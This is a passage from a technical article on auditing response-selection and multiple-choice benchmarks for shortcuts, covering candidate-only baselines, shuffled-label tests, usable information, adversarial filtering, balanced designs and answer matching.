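Cross-validation can also push a score below chance. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, with the right reply in each of four positions exactly 250 times. If the right reply is in the first position unusually often in one fold, it is there less often in the other folds combined. A model that learns the most common position from the training folds will then choose the rarest one in the test fold, and score about 22% on average.

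A shuffled-label test measures what the whole procedure scores when there is nothing to find:

1. In every item, mark a randomly chosen candidate as the right one.
2. Repeat the entire audit on these labels, including the split, the training and any choice between baselines.
3. Record the score, and repeat with new random labels many times.
4. Compare the real score with the distribution of shuffled ones.

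The p-value is the share of labelings, counting the real one, that score at least as high as the real one. With 99 shuffles, it can't go below 1%. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that training has to be repeated for each shuffle because shuffling only the test labels shows whether one trained model beats chance, not whether the procedure can learn anything from the data. Repeating the choice between baselines for each shuffle also corrects for having tried several.

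When items are related, the shuffling has to preserve the relation. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) uses medical data with many recordings per person and shuffles the diagnoses by person, so that all of one person's recordings still share a label. In response selection, the equivalent is to move the "right" mark in the same way in every copy of an item. If copies fall in both the training and test sets, as may have happened with MMMU-Pro, a model can memorise the shuffled answers and score well above 1/k. The auditor then knows that the copies, rather than a cue in the wording, could account for the real score.

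How long the shuffles take depends on the baseline. Brown and colleagues needed 36 minutes to cross-validate their language model, so 99 shuffles would take about 59 hours. Their random forest trains in seconds, so an auditor could run thousands of shuffles with it in a day.

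## What does a near-chance score leave open?

A candidate-only baseline that scores 25% with four candidates, on enough items to make the figure precise, shows only that this model, with this much training data, found no usable pattern in the candidates. A stronger model or a larger training set might have found one. The baseline also could not have found a pattern that involves the context, because it never saw the context. Feng and colleagues compare such a result to being free of one ailment, which does not mean being healthy.

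### Patterns that only the combination shows

Feng and colleagues altered the SNLI dataset to show how much a baseline can miss. In one version, they made three copies of every item and labelled one entailment, one neutral and one contradiction. They then replaced each premise with the name of its label, so the premise of a contradiction was just the word "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model cannot score above a third on this version because every hypothesis appears three times with three different labels, but a model given both parts can score 100% by copying the answer from the premise.

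A premise-only baseline would expose that trick at once, so in the other version they split the answer between the two parts. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair of code words determines the label:

| Premise code word | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
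| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and column of the three-by-three table of code words contains every label once, so either code word alone leaves all three labels equally likely. If the dataset contained only these pairs of code words, both partial-input baselines would score exactly at chance, while a full-input model could score 100% by learning the nine combinations. The hypotheses in this version keep their original wording, however, so a hypothesis-only model could still use the label cues already present in SNLI.

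Real datasets don't contain code words, but an ordinary word in the premise can work in a similar way. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI that scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. When they added the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis-only input, accuracy rose to 74.6%. By their count, this solved 15% of the "hard" items, those the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. That figure matches the 4.5-point gain divided by the 29.9% of items the model had missed, so it appears to be net of any items the model got wrong only after the noun was added.

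In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera. Given only the hypothesis, the model chose entailment. With the word "camera" added, it correctly chose contradiction, although a person would not conclude from that word that nobody is crying. The training examples the model then treated as most similar were mostly captions about children smiling at cameras.

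One noun thus recovered about a quarter of the 18 points that the whole premise adds. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since a noun that appears in both sentences does provide weak evidence of entailment. But a model that uses one noun is not inferring what follows from the premise, and a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect this shortcut.

### Two conversations and two replies

The same thing can happen in a dialogue benchmark, even one designed to make the conversation matter. In the earlier pair of items, Nina's flight lands at nine and the replies are "You'll have to take a taxi, then" and "Just catch the last bus." The taxi is right if Omar says the last bus leaves at half past eight, and the bus is right if he says half past ten. A candidate-only baseline scores 50% on the pair, which is chance. A word-matching scorer also scores 50%, because both conversations mention the last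 bus and so it picks the bus reply both times. Picking the least similar reply gives the taxi both times and the same score. A sentence encoder would probably do no better, since changing one word barely changes the embedding of a conversation.

Yet a one-line rule solves both items by choosing the taxi if the conversation contains "eight" and the bus otherwise. The rule ignores when Nina lands. If her flight landed at seven, she could catch a bus at half past eight, but the rule would still choose the taxi. If a benchmark had thousands of such items, all with the same landing time, both baselines would score at chance, but a model could score 100% without comparing the landing time with the bus time.

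### The argument in bits

Information theory gives a general form of this argument. The entropy H(Y) of a label Y measures the uncertainty about it in bits, and the mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when one learns X. Let C be the context, R a single reply, and Y the label that records whether the reply fits. If the four combinations of bus time and reply are equally common, then

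I(Y; R) = 0, I(Y; C) = 0 and I(Y; C, R) = 1 bit

The label is independent of the reply and independent of the context, but the two together determine it completely. The chain rule of information theory divides the total into two terms:

I(Y; C, R) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; C | R)

A candidate-only baseline tests only the first term, the information in the reply alone. The second term is the information the context adds once the reply is known, whether a model gets it by reading the conversation carefully or by applying the rule about the word "eight". In an ideal dialogue benchmark, the first term would be zero and the second would equal the full entropy of the label. The same is true of the dataset made only of code words, so no candidate-only score can distinguish the two, however strong the baseline or large the test.

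### Usable information

Mutual information also takes no account of how hard a pattern is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the originals do, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone else they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of models that the observer can use:

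H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any model f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the model f gives to the true answer y after seeing x, and ∅ means no input. The usable information I_V is how much the input improves the predictions of the best model in the family V. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information.

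If the candidates are independent of the answer, I_V is zero for every family. But I_V can also be zero for one family when the candidates do reveal the answer, so a failed baseline does not show independence. For example, every right reply in a benchmark might have an even number of letters and every wrong one an odd number. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word cannot learn this rule and would score near chance, while a program that counts letters would score 100%. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same situation for linear predictors, which can extract very little from data that encode the answer in a highly nonlinear form.

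Processing the input can also create usable information. Decrypting the messages does this, and labeling each reply "even" or "odd" during preprocessing would do it for the bag-of-words classifier. So whether a baseline fails depends on both the model and how the auditor presented the text.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned this into a practical measurement. They fine-tuned one model with the input and another with an empty string, then compared the probabilities that the two gave to the right labels of held-out items. SNLI's three labels have an entropy of about 1.58 bits. Averaged over the labels, BERT could use this much of it:

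| Input to BERT | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Premise only | 0.00 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 |
| Both, words in random order | 1.11 |
| Both | 1.19 |

The premise alone is useless for predicting the label because each photo caption came with one hypothesis for every label. But adding the premise to the hypothesis doubles the usable information, so a premise-only baseline at chance would be a poor guide to what the premise contributes.

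The row for random word order is a reason to suspect joint cues. BERT kept about 94% of the usable information when the words were shuffled, so rules about which words occur together might supply much of it. But people can often reconstruct a short caption from its scrambled words, and BERT may be able to do some of this too.

### Too weak a model, too little data

The most common reason a near-chance score misleads is that the baseline is too weak. On MuTual, Cui and colleagues tested three older neural networks designed for response selection. Given the full conversation and all the candidates, the networks scored 24.1%, 26.0% and 29.9%, where chance is 25%. RoBERTa scored 43.7% with the conversations deleted. An auditor who had used one of the older networks as the candidate-only baseline would probably have found a score near chance and reported that the dataset was free of shortcuts.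 MuTual had only about 7,100 training items, and the older networks, unlike RoBERTa, had not been pretrained on a large body of text.

A benchmark on which 2019 models scored near chance may also contain shortcuts that newer models can use. Balepur and colleagues point out that the bag-of-words and BERT-type models common in earlier partial-input studies cannot use the strategies that reasoning models apply to answer options, such as ruling out false ones or guessing the missing question. The result also depends on the test procedure. GoldenSwag seemed to have fewer shortcuts than HellaSwag when models were prompted, but more when they were fine-tuned.

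Even a strong model can miss a shortcut if it has too little training data. Brown and colleagues found that in CV-Bench's depth questions, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, while bookcases were the closer object in none of 42. A baseline trained on a tenth of the questions would have only about six that mention books, which is little to learn from. Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 extra questions made with the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score without the video rose from 25.9 to 44.7, nearly as much as its score with the video.

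A more powerful family of models also needs more data. Xu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error in estimating usable information. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of items but grows with the complexity of the family. An auditor with a few hundred items may therefore have to choose between a model too simple to express the cue and one that cannot learn it from so few examples. Training on a quarter, half and all of the items provides a partial check. If the score is still rising between half and all of the items, the final score understates the leak.

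### Conversations the model has already read

A system can also pick the right reply because it remembers the conversation from training. In *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) compared the test and training items of two widely used collections. They counted a test item as identical to a training item if both its context and its reply had the same words. This was true of 23.15% of DailyDialog's test items and 34.49% of those in a common split of OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television dialogue. DailyDialog's makers gathered conversations from websites for learners of English, which probably shared teaching material. OpenSubtitles listed versions of the same film separately, such as the South Korean *My Sassy Girl* and its American remake.

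Wen and colleagues then trained a small language model, T5-small, to write replies. On DailyDialog, its score on a version of BLEU fell from about 34 on the original test set to about 8 after they removed near-duplicates. On OpenSubtitles, it fell from 15 to 3. When the input was "Nice to see you, Patrick", the model replied "Bob! I hear your team won the match." This was the stored reply word for word, although nothing in the greeting reveals Bob's name or the match.

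A model with that memory would also choose Bob's reply from a list. If the distractors were random, each would be the right reply to some other conversation, so the model would have to remember which message followed which context, not just the messages themselves. Like the code words, this memory is a joint cue that a candidate-only baseline would miss, and word matching would not detect it either.

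Large language models may have seen the test conversations in training. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a public collection of training text that includes the logs of all Ubuntu-related channels on the Freenode chat server. The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus also comes from public logs of Ubuntu chat rooms, so a model trained on the Pile has probably seen many of the corpus's conversations with the right replies in place. The effect on Ubuntu scores could be small, because a model doesn't necessarily remember its training text and the chat logs make up less than 1% of the Pile.

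Evidence from multiple-choice tests suggests that the effect of having test questions online varies. In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues searched the web for sampled questions and found 47% of those from TruthfulQA and 45% of those from MMLU. Ten language models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the others, but on TruthfulQA they averaged 76% and 78%. Questions that end up on study websites may also be easier for other reasons.

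A model that has memorised a published item and its answer may recognise the right candidate without the context, so a prompted baseline that uses the same model could score above chance. A small classifier trained only on the benchmark's own items would not reveal this, because its training data does not include the web pages where the items and answers were published.

### Wrong answer keys

If a benchmark's answer key were random, every baseline would score at chance, and so would every model given the full input. A low baseline score therefore means little without evidence that somebody can solve the items. Cui and colleagues provide this evidence for MuTual, on which three language-technology researchers averaged 93.8%. They also concede that some replies marked wrong might be reasonable in extreme cases.

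A benchmark can look harder only because more of its questions have several right answers. Balepur and colleagues estimate that 22% of the questions in MMLU-Pro have more than one right answer, compared with 10% in the original MMLU. The average accuracy of their ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. Two acceptable replies would have the same effect in a dialogue benchmark.

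Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a way to find suspicious labels. They score each item by how many bits the input adds to the model's prediction of the official answer:

PVI = log₂ (probability with the input) − log₂ (probability without it)

A negative value means that the input made the model less confident in the official answer. The paper lists the ten items with the lowest values in CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and describes some as mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed", which CoLA marks as ungrammatical. Benchmark developers could rank dialogue items the same way using a full-input model and reread the lowest-ranked ones, which would include hard items as well as items with wrong answer keys.

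### Is it enough to pass both baselines?

Near-chance scores on both a candidate-only and a similarity baseline don't rule out every shortcut. The candidate-only baseline uses only the replies, and the similarity baseline compares them with the conversation only by closeness of wording or subject. Neither detects the cue in the taxi and bus items, and research on other tasks suggests that cues of this sort are common in real data.

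*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that among MultiNLI training items whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not. A similarity baseline would detect that pattern. But in 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever this mismatch occurs. A hypothesis-only baseline cannot use this rule, and in a similarity score the negation counts like any other unmatched word.

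McCoy and colleagues tested whether models had learned the overlap rule by writing sentence pairs that break it, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor". BERT and three other models almost always answered "entailment". They scored nearly 100% where the rule gives the right answer and mostly below 10% where it does not. Guessing would have scored 50%. The experiment did not test whether the models had also learned to use negation, which is only one possible addition to the overlap rule.

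The widest search for joint cues used VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched its training set for simple rules that predict an answer from a few words in the question, a few objects in the image, or both. They found about 1.12 million rules, though many overlap, which inflates the total. About 90% needed both the question and the image. One rule answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right on 98% of the 667 training questions it applied to, but wrong when someone asked about a soccer field in the background.

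Full-input models appear to use such rules. Another rule gives the answer "skateboarding" when the question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the image contains a skateboard. Two full-input models gave that answer on all 31 validation questions the rule applied to, including the four where it was wrong, while a question-only model never did. Dancette and colleagues also tested seven training methods meant to stop models from relying on the question alone. None improved accuracy by more than half a point on questions where every rule fails. A question-only model scored 44% on VQA v2, so the dataset would have failed a partial-input test, but removing the cues in the question would not have removed the rule about rackets.

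In dialogue, at least three kinds of joint cue can survive both baselines:

- **Speaker role.** Customers and support agents take turns in a help chat, and the distractors are random messages about the same product. Messages from agents are right as often as messages from customers, so a candidate-only model learns nothing. But if the customer spoke last, the right reply comes from an agent. With three distractors, each equally likely to come from either side, a model that discards the wrong role and guesses among the rest would score about 47%, where chance is 25%.
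- **Reply type.** If the last message asks "When?", the right reply probably contains a time. The candidates alone do not show whether the question asked for a time or a place, and "when" has no words in common with "nine o'clock". A sentence encoder trained to match questions with answers might find this cue, whereas TF-IDF would not.
- **A single keyword.** One word or phrase in the context goes with one in the reply, as "eight" goes with "taxi". Cui and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa did well on MuTual's questions about attitudes because it had learned links such as "play football" with "excited". In another of their examples, a waiter is talking to a customer, and one of the wrong replies begins "Hurry up honey". A model could reject that reply just because the conversation contains "Ma'am".

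Each of these cues is a small part of real conversational skill. People expect a time after "When?" and find it odd when a waiter calls a customer "honey". But a model can pick the correct response by using one or two words and ignoring everything else the speakers said.

An auditor can test for any cue on this list, but not for every possible cue. Feng and colleagues note that anyone who could write all the necessary tests would already have rules that solve the task. Removing every pattern would not make sense either, because a benchmark needs the right reply to be predictable from the conversation in some way. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in a dataset, while too much discards meaningful signal.

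### Why the test is still worth running

The claim that every point a system scores above chance comes from using the conversation can be true only if a candidate-only baseline scores near chance. But no number of near-chance baseline scores can prove the claim. A high score is much more informative than a low one because it refutes the claim, as a single run without the conversations did for MuTual.

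A low score is still somewhat informative if the baseline is at least as strong as the system under test. If such a baseline scores 25% on a four-candidate benchmark and the full-input system scores 70%, the system must be getting something from the context. Srikanth and Rudinger treat this use of context as a necessary part of inference and do not attempt to say what would be sufficient. In the code-word dataset, a model would also use the context, but only to get one code word.

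A benchmark with no shortcuts might still measure a skill other than understanding conversation. In one MuTual item, a man says it is five in the afternoon and New York is six hours behind, and the right reply gives the time there as eleven in the morning. The item mainly tests subtraction. RoBERTa scored 73.1% on test items with two messages of context, which make up a third of the test set, and 71.2% on those with the longest conversations. Cui and colleagues conclude that MuTual is difficult because of the reasoning it requires, not because of long or complex conversations. Whether that reasoning counts as understanding a conversation depends on what the benchmark's users want to know.

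Other faults in a benchmark need their own tests. Balepur and colleagues found no HellaSwag questions online, but every one they checked broke at least two of their rules for writing test items. Removing the items with shortcuts from all 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of their ten models, but removing the items that broke two or more writing rules moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random did. A candidate-only baseline could have scored at chance on many of those badly written items, because an ambiguous question does not make the right answer stand out.

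## What can a benchmark's authors do when a baseline beats chance?

The authors can filter out the items the baseline solves, reuse each reply so that its wording can't reveal whether it is correct, edit the faulty candidates, or stop offering candidates. Filtering has been used the longest, mostly on benchmarks that ask for the next sentence of a passage instead of the next message in a conversation.

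### Adversarial filtering in SWAG

Adversarial filtering trains a baseline on a dataset, replaces or discards what the baseline gets right, and repeats. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced it to build 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. The context is a caption plus the first words of the following caption, and the system picks the right ending from four. The real caption supplies the right ending. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each context, and this loop selected from them:

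1. Choose nine wrong endings for each context.
2. Train a set of classifiers on a random 80% of the contexts to tell right endings from wrong ones.
3. In the other 20%, find the wrong endings that the classifiers score below the right one. Replace two of these with unused endings that the classifiers find more convincing.
4. Draw a new random split and repeat until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.

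Crowd workers then saw the right ending with five of the nine remaining wrong endings, and the researchers dropped any wrong ending that a worker called gibberish or judged the best.

The classifiers used surface features, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was to a language model. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. But a stronger model, an LSTM with pretrained ELMo word vectors, still scored 43.6% on the finished dataset using only the endings, where chance is 25%. The paper that introduced SWAG reported this result and warned that subtle artifacts probably remained. The best full-input model scored 59.2%, and people scored 88%.

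BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, retrained it on the endings alone, and it scored 74.8%, the score expected if a shortcut solved about 66% of the items and the model guessed on the rest. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, so most of the leak was in the choice of words. The best ELMo model had scored less than that with the full text.

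### HellaSwag, and what a filter cannot see

For HellaSwag, the same team reran the loop with a fresh copy of BERT-Large as the classifier in each round. The source of the wrong endings mattered as much as the classifier. When the language model that had written SWAG's endings generated them, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, apparently because too few of the endings could pass for human writing. Its accuracy fell below 30% with endings from OpenAI's first GPT model.

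Longer endings were harder to disguise. On how-to articles from the website WikiHow, BERT's accuracy settled at about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three. The researchers chose two sentences, which people could still judge easily.

Human checking then undid some of the filtering. On the video captions, the filter had lowered BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of the surviving wrong endings were realistic. Replacing those endings and keeping the contexts that people agreed on raised human accuracy to 94%, but it also raised BERT's to 54.7% on the validation items, so part of the difficulty the filter had created was ambiguity. On the full test set, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

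Newer models can answer much of HellaSwag without the context, as the earlier fine-tuning results showed. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the context for ten models, and all ten picked the right ending in 18% of the items. Flaws in the wrong endings may explain this. One recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 10,042 validation items, and it found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of 68.6% of items and in 24.1% of right endings.

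Filtering against one model leaves in the patterns that model can't detect. If distractors are both longer and less grammatical than right replies, a filter that measures only length will swap distractors until the lengths match and its accuracy falls to chance. Because it doesn't select for grammar, the distractors will still be less grammatical, and another model could use that difference to pick the right reply. The filter's final score is also poor evidence that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because the authors chose the items to produce that score. They need a score from a different, preferably stronger model that had no part in the filtering.

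### AFLite

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", drops whole items instead of replacing distractors, so authors can apply it to a finished dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small random part of the data (10% for SNLI), then set that part aside.
2. Use the model to turn every remaining item into a vector.
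3. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
5. Drop the most predictable items, up to a fixed number per round and only above a set threshold. Repeat until too few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

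On the SNLI inference dataset, the strictest filter cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. The table gives accuracy on the original dataset and on three filtered versions, each made with a different model's vectors. Chance accuracy is about a third.

| Model behind the filter | RoBERTa (%) | BERT (%) | RoBERTa, hypothesis only (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 92.6 | 91.3 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
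| ESIM with GloVe vectors | 78.9 | 74.7 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 71.4 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 57.0 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

The loss of data explains little of the fall, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 items. Stronger filters removed more, but even the strongest left the hypothesis-only model about 15 points above chance. The vectors described the premise and hypothesis together, so AFLite dropped items that were easy for any reason, including good items that a competent reader finds easy, and human accuracy fell by ten points. In a response-selection benchmark, authors could limit this damage by giving the filter only the candidates.

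The choice of filter also affects comparisons between systems. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the original data, by 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa and by 9.6 after filtering with BERT. The order stayed the same, and BERT-Large was the best model on HellaSwag even though it had served as the filter. But the gap can nearly double with the choice of filter, so it is a poor measure of how far apart two systems are. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) names this problem in its title.

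### Balanced designs

A balanced design gives each reply two roles, so that it is right in one context and wrong in another. In the smallest case, contexts c₁ and c₂ share the candidates r₁ and r₂:

| Context | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | right | wrong |
| c₂ | wrong | right |

A scorer that judges replies one by one without the context gives each reply the same score in both items. If it scores r₁ higher, it picks r₁ both times and is right only in c₁, and likewise for r₂ and c₂. Without ties, it therefore gets exactly n of the 2n items right in a benchmark made of n such pairs. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, it gets half of the tied items right on average.

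The result holds for any model, even one that has memorised the test set. On a fully balanced benchmark, a candidate-only baseline can therefore only detect construction errors, such as a reply that appears in one role but not the other. The two items in each pair share their candidates, so they also have to stay in the same split.

The proof does not cover a similarity scorer, because the scorer's score s(c, r) changes with the context. Suppose one context is Nina's conversation about the airport, the other is a conversation about a bland soup, and the replies are "You could take a taxi from the airport" and "The soup needs salt". A candidate-only model gets one of the two items right, but a program that counts shared words gets both. To prevent this, the two contexts have to share a subject, as in the earlier items where only the time of the last bus differed.

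In visual question answering, *Yin and Yang* (2015) set the precedent by taking yes/no questions about clip-art scenes and collecting altered scenes in which the answer was the opposite. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to photographs and to all kinds of question. Workers saw a question, its answer and 24 photos similar to the original, and were asked to pick a photo for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photo.

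The pairs were imperfect. Workers found no suitable photo for 22% of the questions, for example when they needed a banana that was not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new photo was the same as for the old one. A question-only model's score fell only from 48.2% to 43.0%. Even perfect pairs guarantee only that such a model cannot exceed 50%, and this one was below 50% before the balancing, so the small fall does not mean that the design failed. The rule about rackets and tennis that Dancette and colleagues later found in the same dataset uses both the question and the image, so balancing the questions could not remove it.

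Scoring by pairs makes the design stricter. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports accuracy over complementary pairs, where a system must answer correctly for both scenes. Always giving the most common answer scores about 50% on single scenes but 0% on pairs. In a response-selection benchmark with two candidates, a candidate-only model would likewise score 0% on pairs, while random guessing would score 25%.

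### Repairing single items

Authors who know which candidate gives an item away can replace that candidate. Exam writers are normally told to make the options similar in content, but in the exothermic-reaction question the car engine was the only option not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer answered correctly without the question.

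However, the repaired item still has an odd one out. The model now chose the glass bottle, and its stated reason was that the other three all heat or preserve things. The repair replaced a cue to the right answer with a cue to a wrong one, which lowers the options-only score without making the options alike. Authors should therefore check which option a baseline chooses after a repair, as well as whether it fails. This result comes from a single item and a single model.

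Repairs can also introduce new errors. In the BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B to correct the writing errors in questions from TruthfulQA. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had a new error. Correcting the language does not necessarily remove a shortcut either. PIQA asks which of two solutions to an everyday physical problem is sensible, and Global PIQA is a version that people corrected by hand. Chizhov and colleagues found that the share of questions with errors in the wrong option fell from 34% in the original to 15% in the corrected version. Without the question, however, Gemma 3 12B scored 77.1% on the original and 79.7% on the English part of the corrected version. The English part has only about 100 questions, so the rise could be luck, but there is no sign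 that the corrections reduced the shortcut.

### Dropping the candidates

A benchmark's authors can remove the candidates, so that a system has nothing to compare and a candidate-only baseline has no input. Chandak and colleagues argue for this approach, which they call answer matching. The system sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second language model checks whether it means the same as a stored reference answer.

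One study compared marking methods on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check answers by rule. It measured agreement with the rule-based marks using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without the options. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference answer and 0.98 when it matched them against it. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. On science and general-knowledge questions, which people marked, recent matchers agreed with the markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other.

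Matching also changed how some systems ranked on these tests and made the tests harder. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by more than 20 points. Matching need not take more compute than multiple choice, because models tend to write longer responses when they are given options.

The main drawback of matching is that it excludes many questions, because each one must be specific enough to answer without the options and have only one correct answer. After removing the others, Chandak and colleagues had fewer than half of their questions left, and those leaned towards science and mathematics. They did not test whether a system could fool the matcher with vague answers or several answers at once.

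Matching suits dialogue poorly. If the stored reply offers Nina a taxi, a matcher would mark down an equally good offer to collect her by car. Matching would work better for questions about a conversation, such as what time it is in New York. Cui and colleagues built MuTual from exam questions of this kind, so a free-answer version could use the original questions, but it would no longer test replies. Benchmark authors could instead show a system one candidate at a time and ask whether it fits. In the mathematics comparison, this one-at-a-time method had a π of 0.43, better than ordinary multiple choice but far behind matching.

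### Tests for cues that need the context

None of these repairs rules out a joint cue, such as a link between "eight" in the conversation and "taxi" in the reply. Authors can look for joint cues by changing the context and observing what a full-input system does.

The simplest change is to give each item the conversation from another item. A system that chooses the same replies as before isn't using the conversation. Chizhov and colleagues ran a milder version, deleting the context or replacing it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text. On average, 68% of the models' choices on HellaSwag stayed the same after deletion, which they take as a sign that the context isn't decisive in those items.

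A model's choices with and without the context often match simply because both are right, so a high match rate shows less for a strong model than for a weak one. Qwen 2.5 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that saw all four endings together, scored 92% with the context and 70% without it. If its successes in the two conditions were unrelated, its choices would still match on about 65% of items, and they actually matched on 70%. Pythia, a much weaker model, scored 46% and 37%, which would give a match rate of about 28%, but its choices matched on 71%. Pythia was clearly choosing by the endings, but the evidence that Qwen did so is weak. Authors should report the expected match rate beside the observed one.

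The kind of replacement also matters. Gemma 3 12B scored 79.2% on HellaSwag with the context, 64.6% with the context deleted and 52.3% with the filler in its place. As with the reward models that Xu and colleagues tested, deletion and replacement test different things, and a paper should state which one it used.

A model trained on only the last message and the candidates can use any cue that links the two, such as "When?" followed by a reply that contains a time. If it does nearly as well as a model trained on the whole conversation and the candidates, the benchmark tests single exchanges, however long its conversations are. That may not be a flaw, since the last message often determines a good reply, but it contradicts any claim that the benchmark requires following several turns.

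**Shuffling the messages** shows whether a system uses their order. A small drop in score, like that of the joint RoBERTa on MuTual, is ambiguous because a reader can sometimes work out the original order. It therefore helps to have people take the shuffled test too.

**Editing the context so that the right reply changes.** This is the most informative test, and Srikanth and Rudinger used it to show that a model did rely on its premises. It is also a balanced design made by hand, since the same replies swap roles. A careless edit can leave a keyword that predicts the answer, as "eight" predicted the taxi. The authors can prevent this by varying more than one fact:

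| Nina lands at | The last bus leaves at | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| seven | half past eight | bus |
| nine | half past eight | taxi |
| nine | half past ten | bus |
| eleven | half past ten | taxi |

Each bus time now appears once with each answer, so a rule that looks only at the bus time scores 50%, as does any candidate-only model. A rule that looks only at the landing time still scores 75%, because landing at seven always means the bus and landing at eleven always means the taxi. A longer chain of the same kind, with six bus times and seven landing times, lowers that to 58%. A system that scores well above 58% has to combine the two times. People who haven't seen the intended answers should label the edited items, because Goyal and colleagues' new photos often kept the old answer.

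### What a benchmark paper should report

Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets for the BenchMarker audit and found that 23% reported no quality control. A candidate-only check takes little space to report. MuTual's published figures include only some of what a useful report contains. The intervals below assume 886 independent test items.

| Scorer | Text seen in training | Text seen in testing | R@1 (%) | 95% interval |
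|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | word frequencies only | conversation and replies | 27.9 | 24.9–30.9 |
| RoBERTa, separate | conversation and replies | replies | 43.7 | 40.4–47.0 |
| RoBERTa, joint | conversation and replies | replies | 47.7 | 44.4–51.0 |
| RoBERTa, joint | conversation and replies | conversation and replies | 68.6 | 65.5–71.7 |

The most important missing baseline is a model trained on the replies alone, which would probably score higher than the two models that were trained with the conversation and tested without it. The report should list every baseline the authors tried, including those that scored near chance. For each one, it should give the model, the number of training items, how the authors split them, whether the model scored the candidates separately or together, and how well it fit the training items.

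The authors should also report each full-input system's score on both the full test set and the hard subset, which contains the items that the best candidate-only baseline got wrong. The second score cannot be calculated from MuTual's published totals. The joint RoBERTa scored 68.6% with the conversations and 47.7% without them, so it could have been right on anything from 40% to 100% of the hard items. A random guesser still scores 25% on a hard subset, but a system that relies on the same cue as the baseline can score far below that. Scores on the hard subset also have wider confidence intervals, because a baseline score of 47.7% leaves only about 463 of the 886 items. If the authors publish the baseline's choice for every item, other researchers can score future systems on the same subset.
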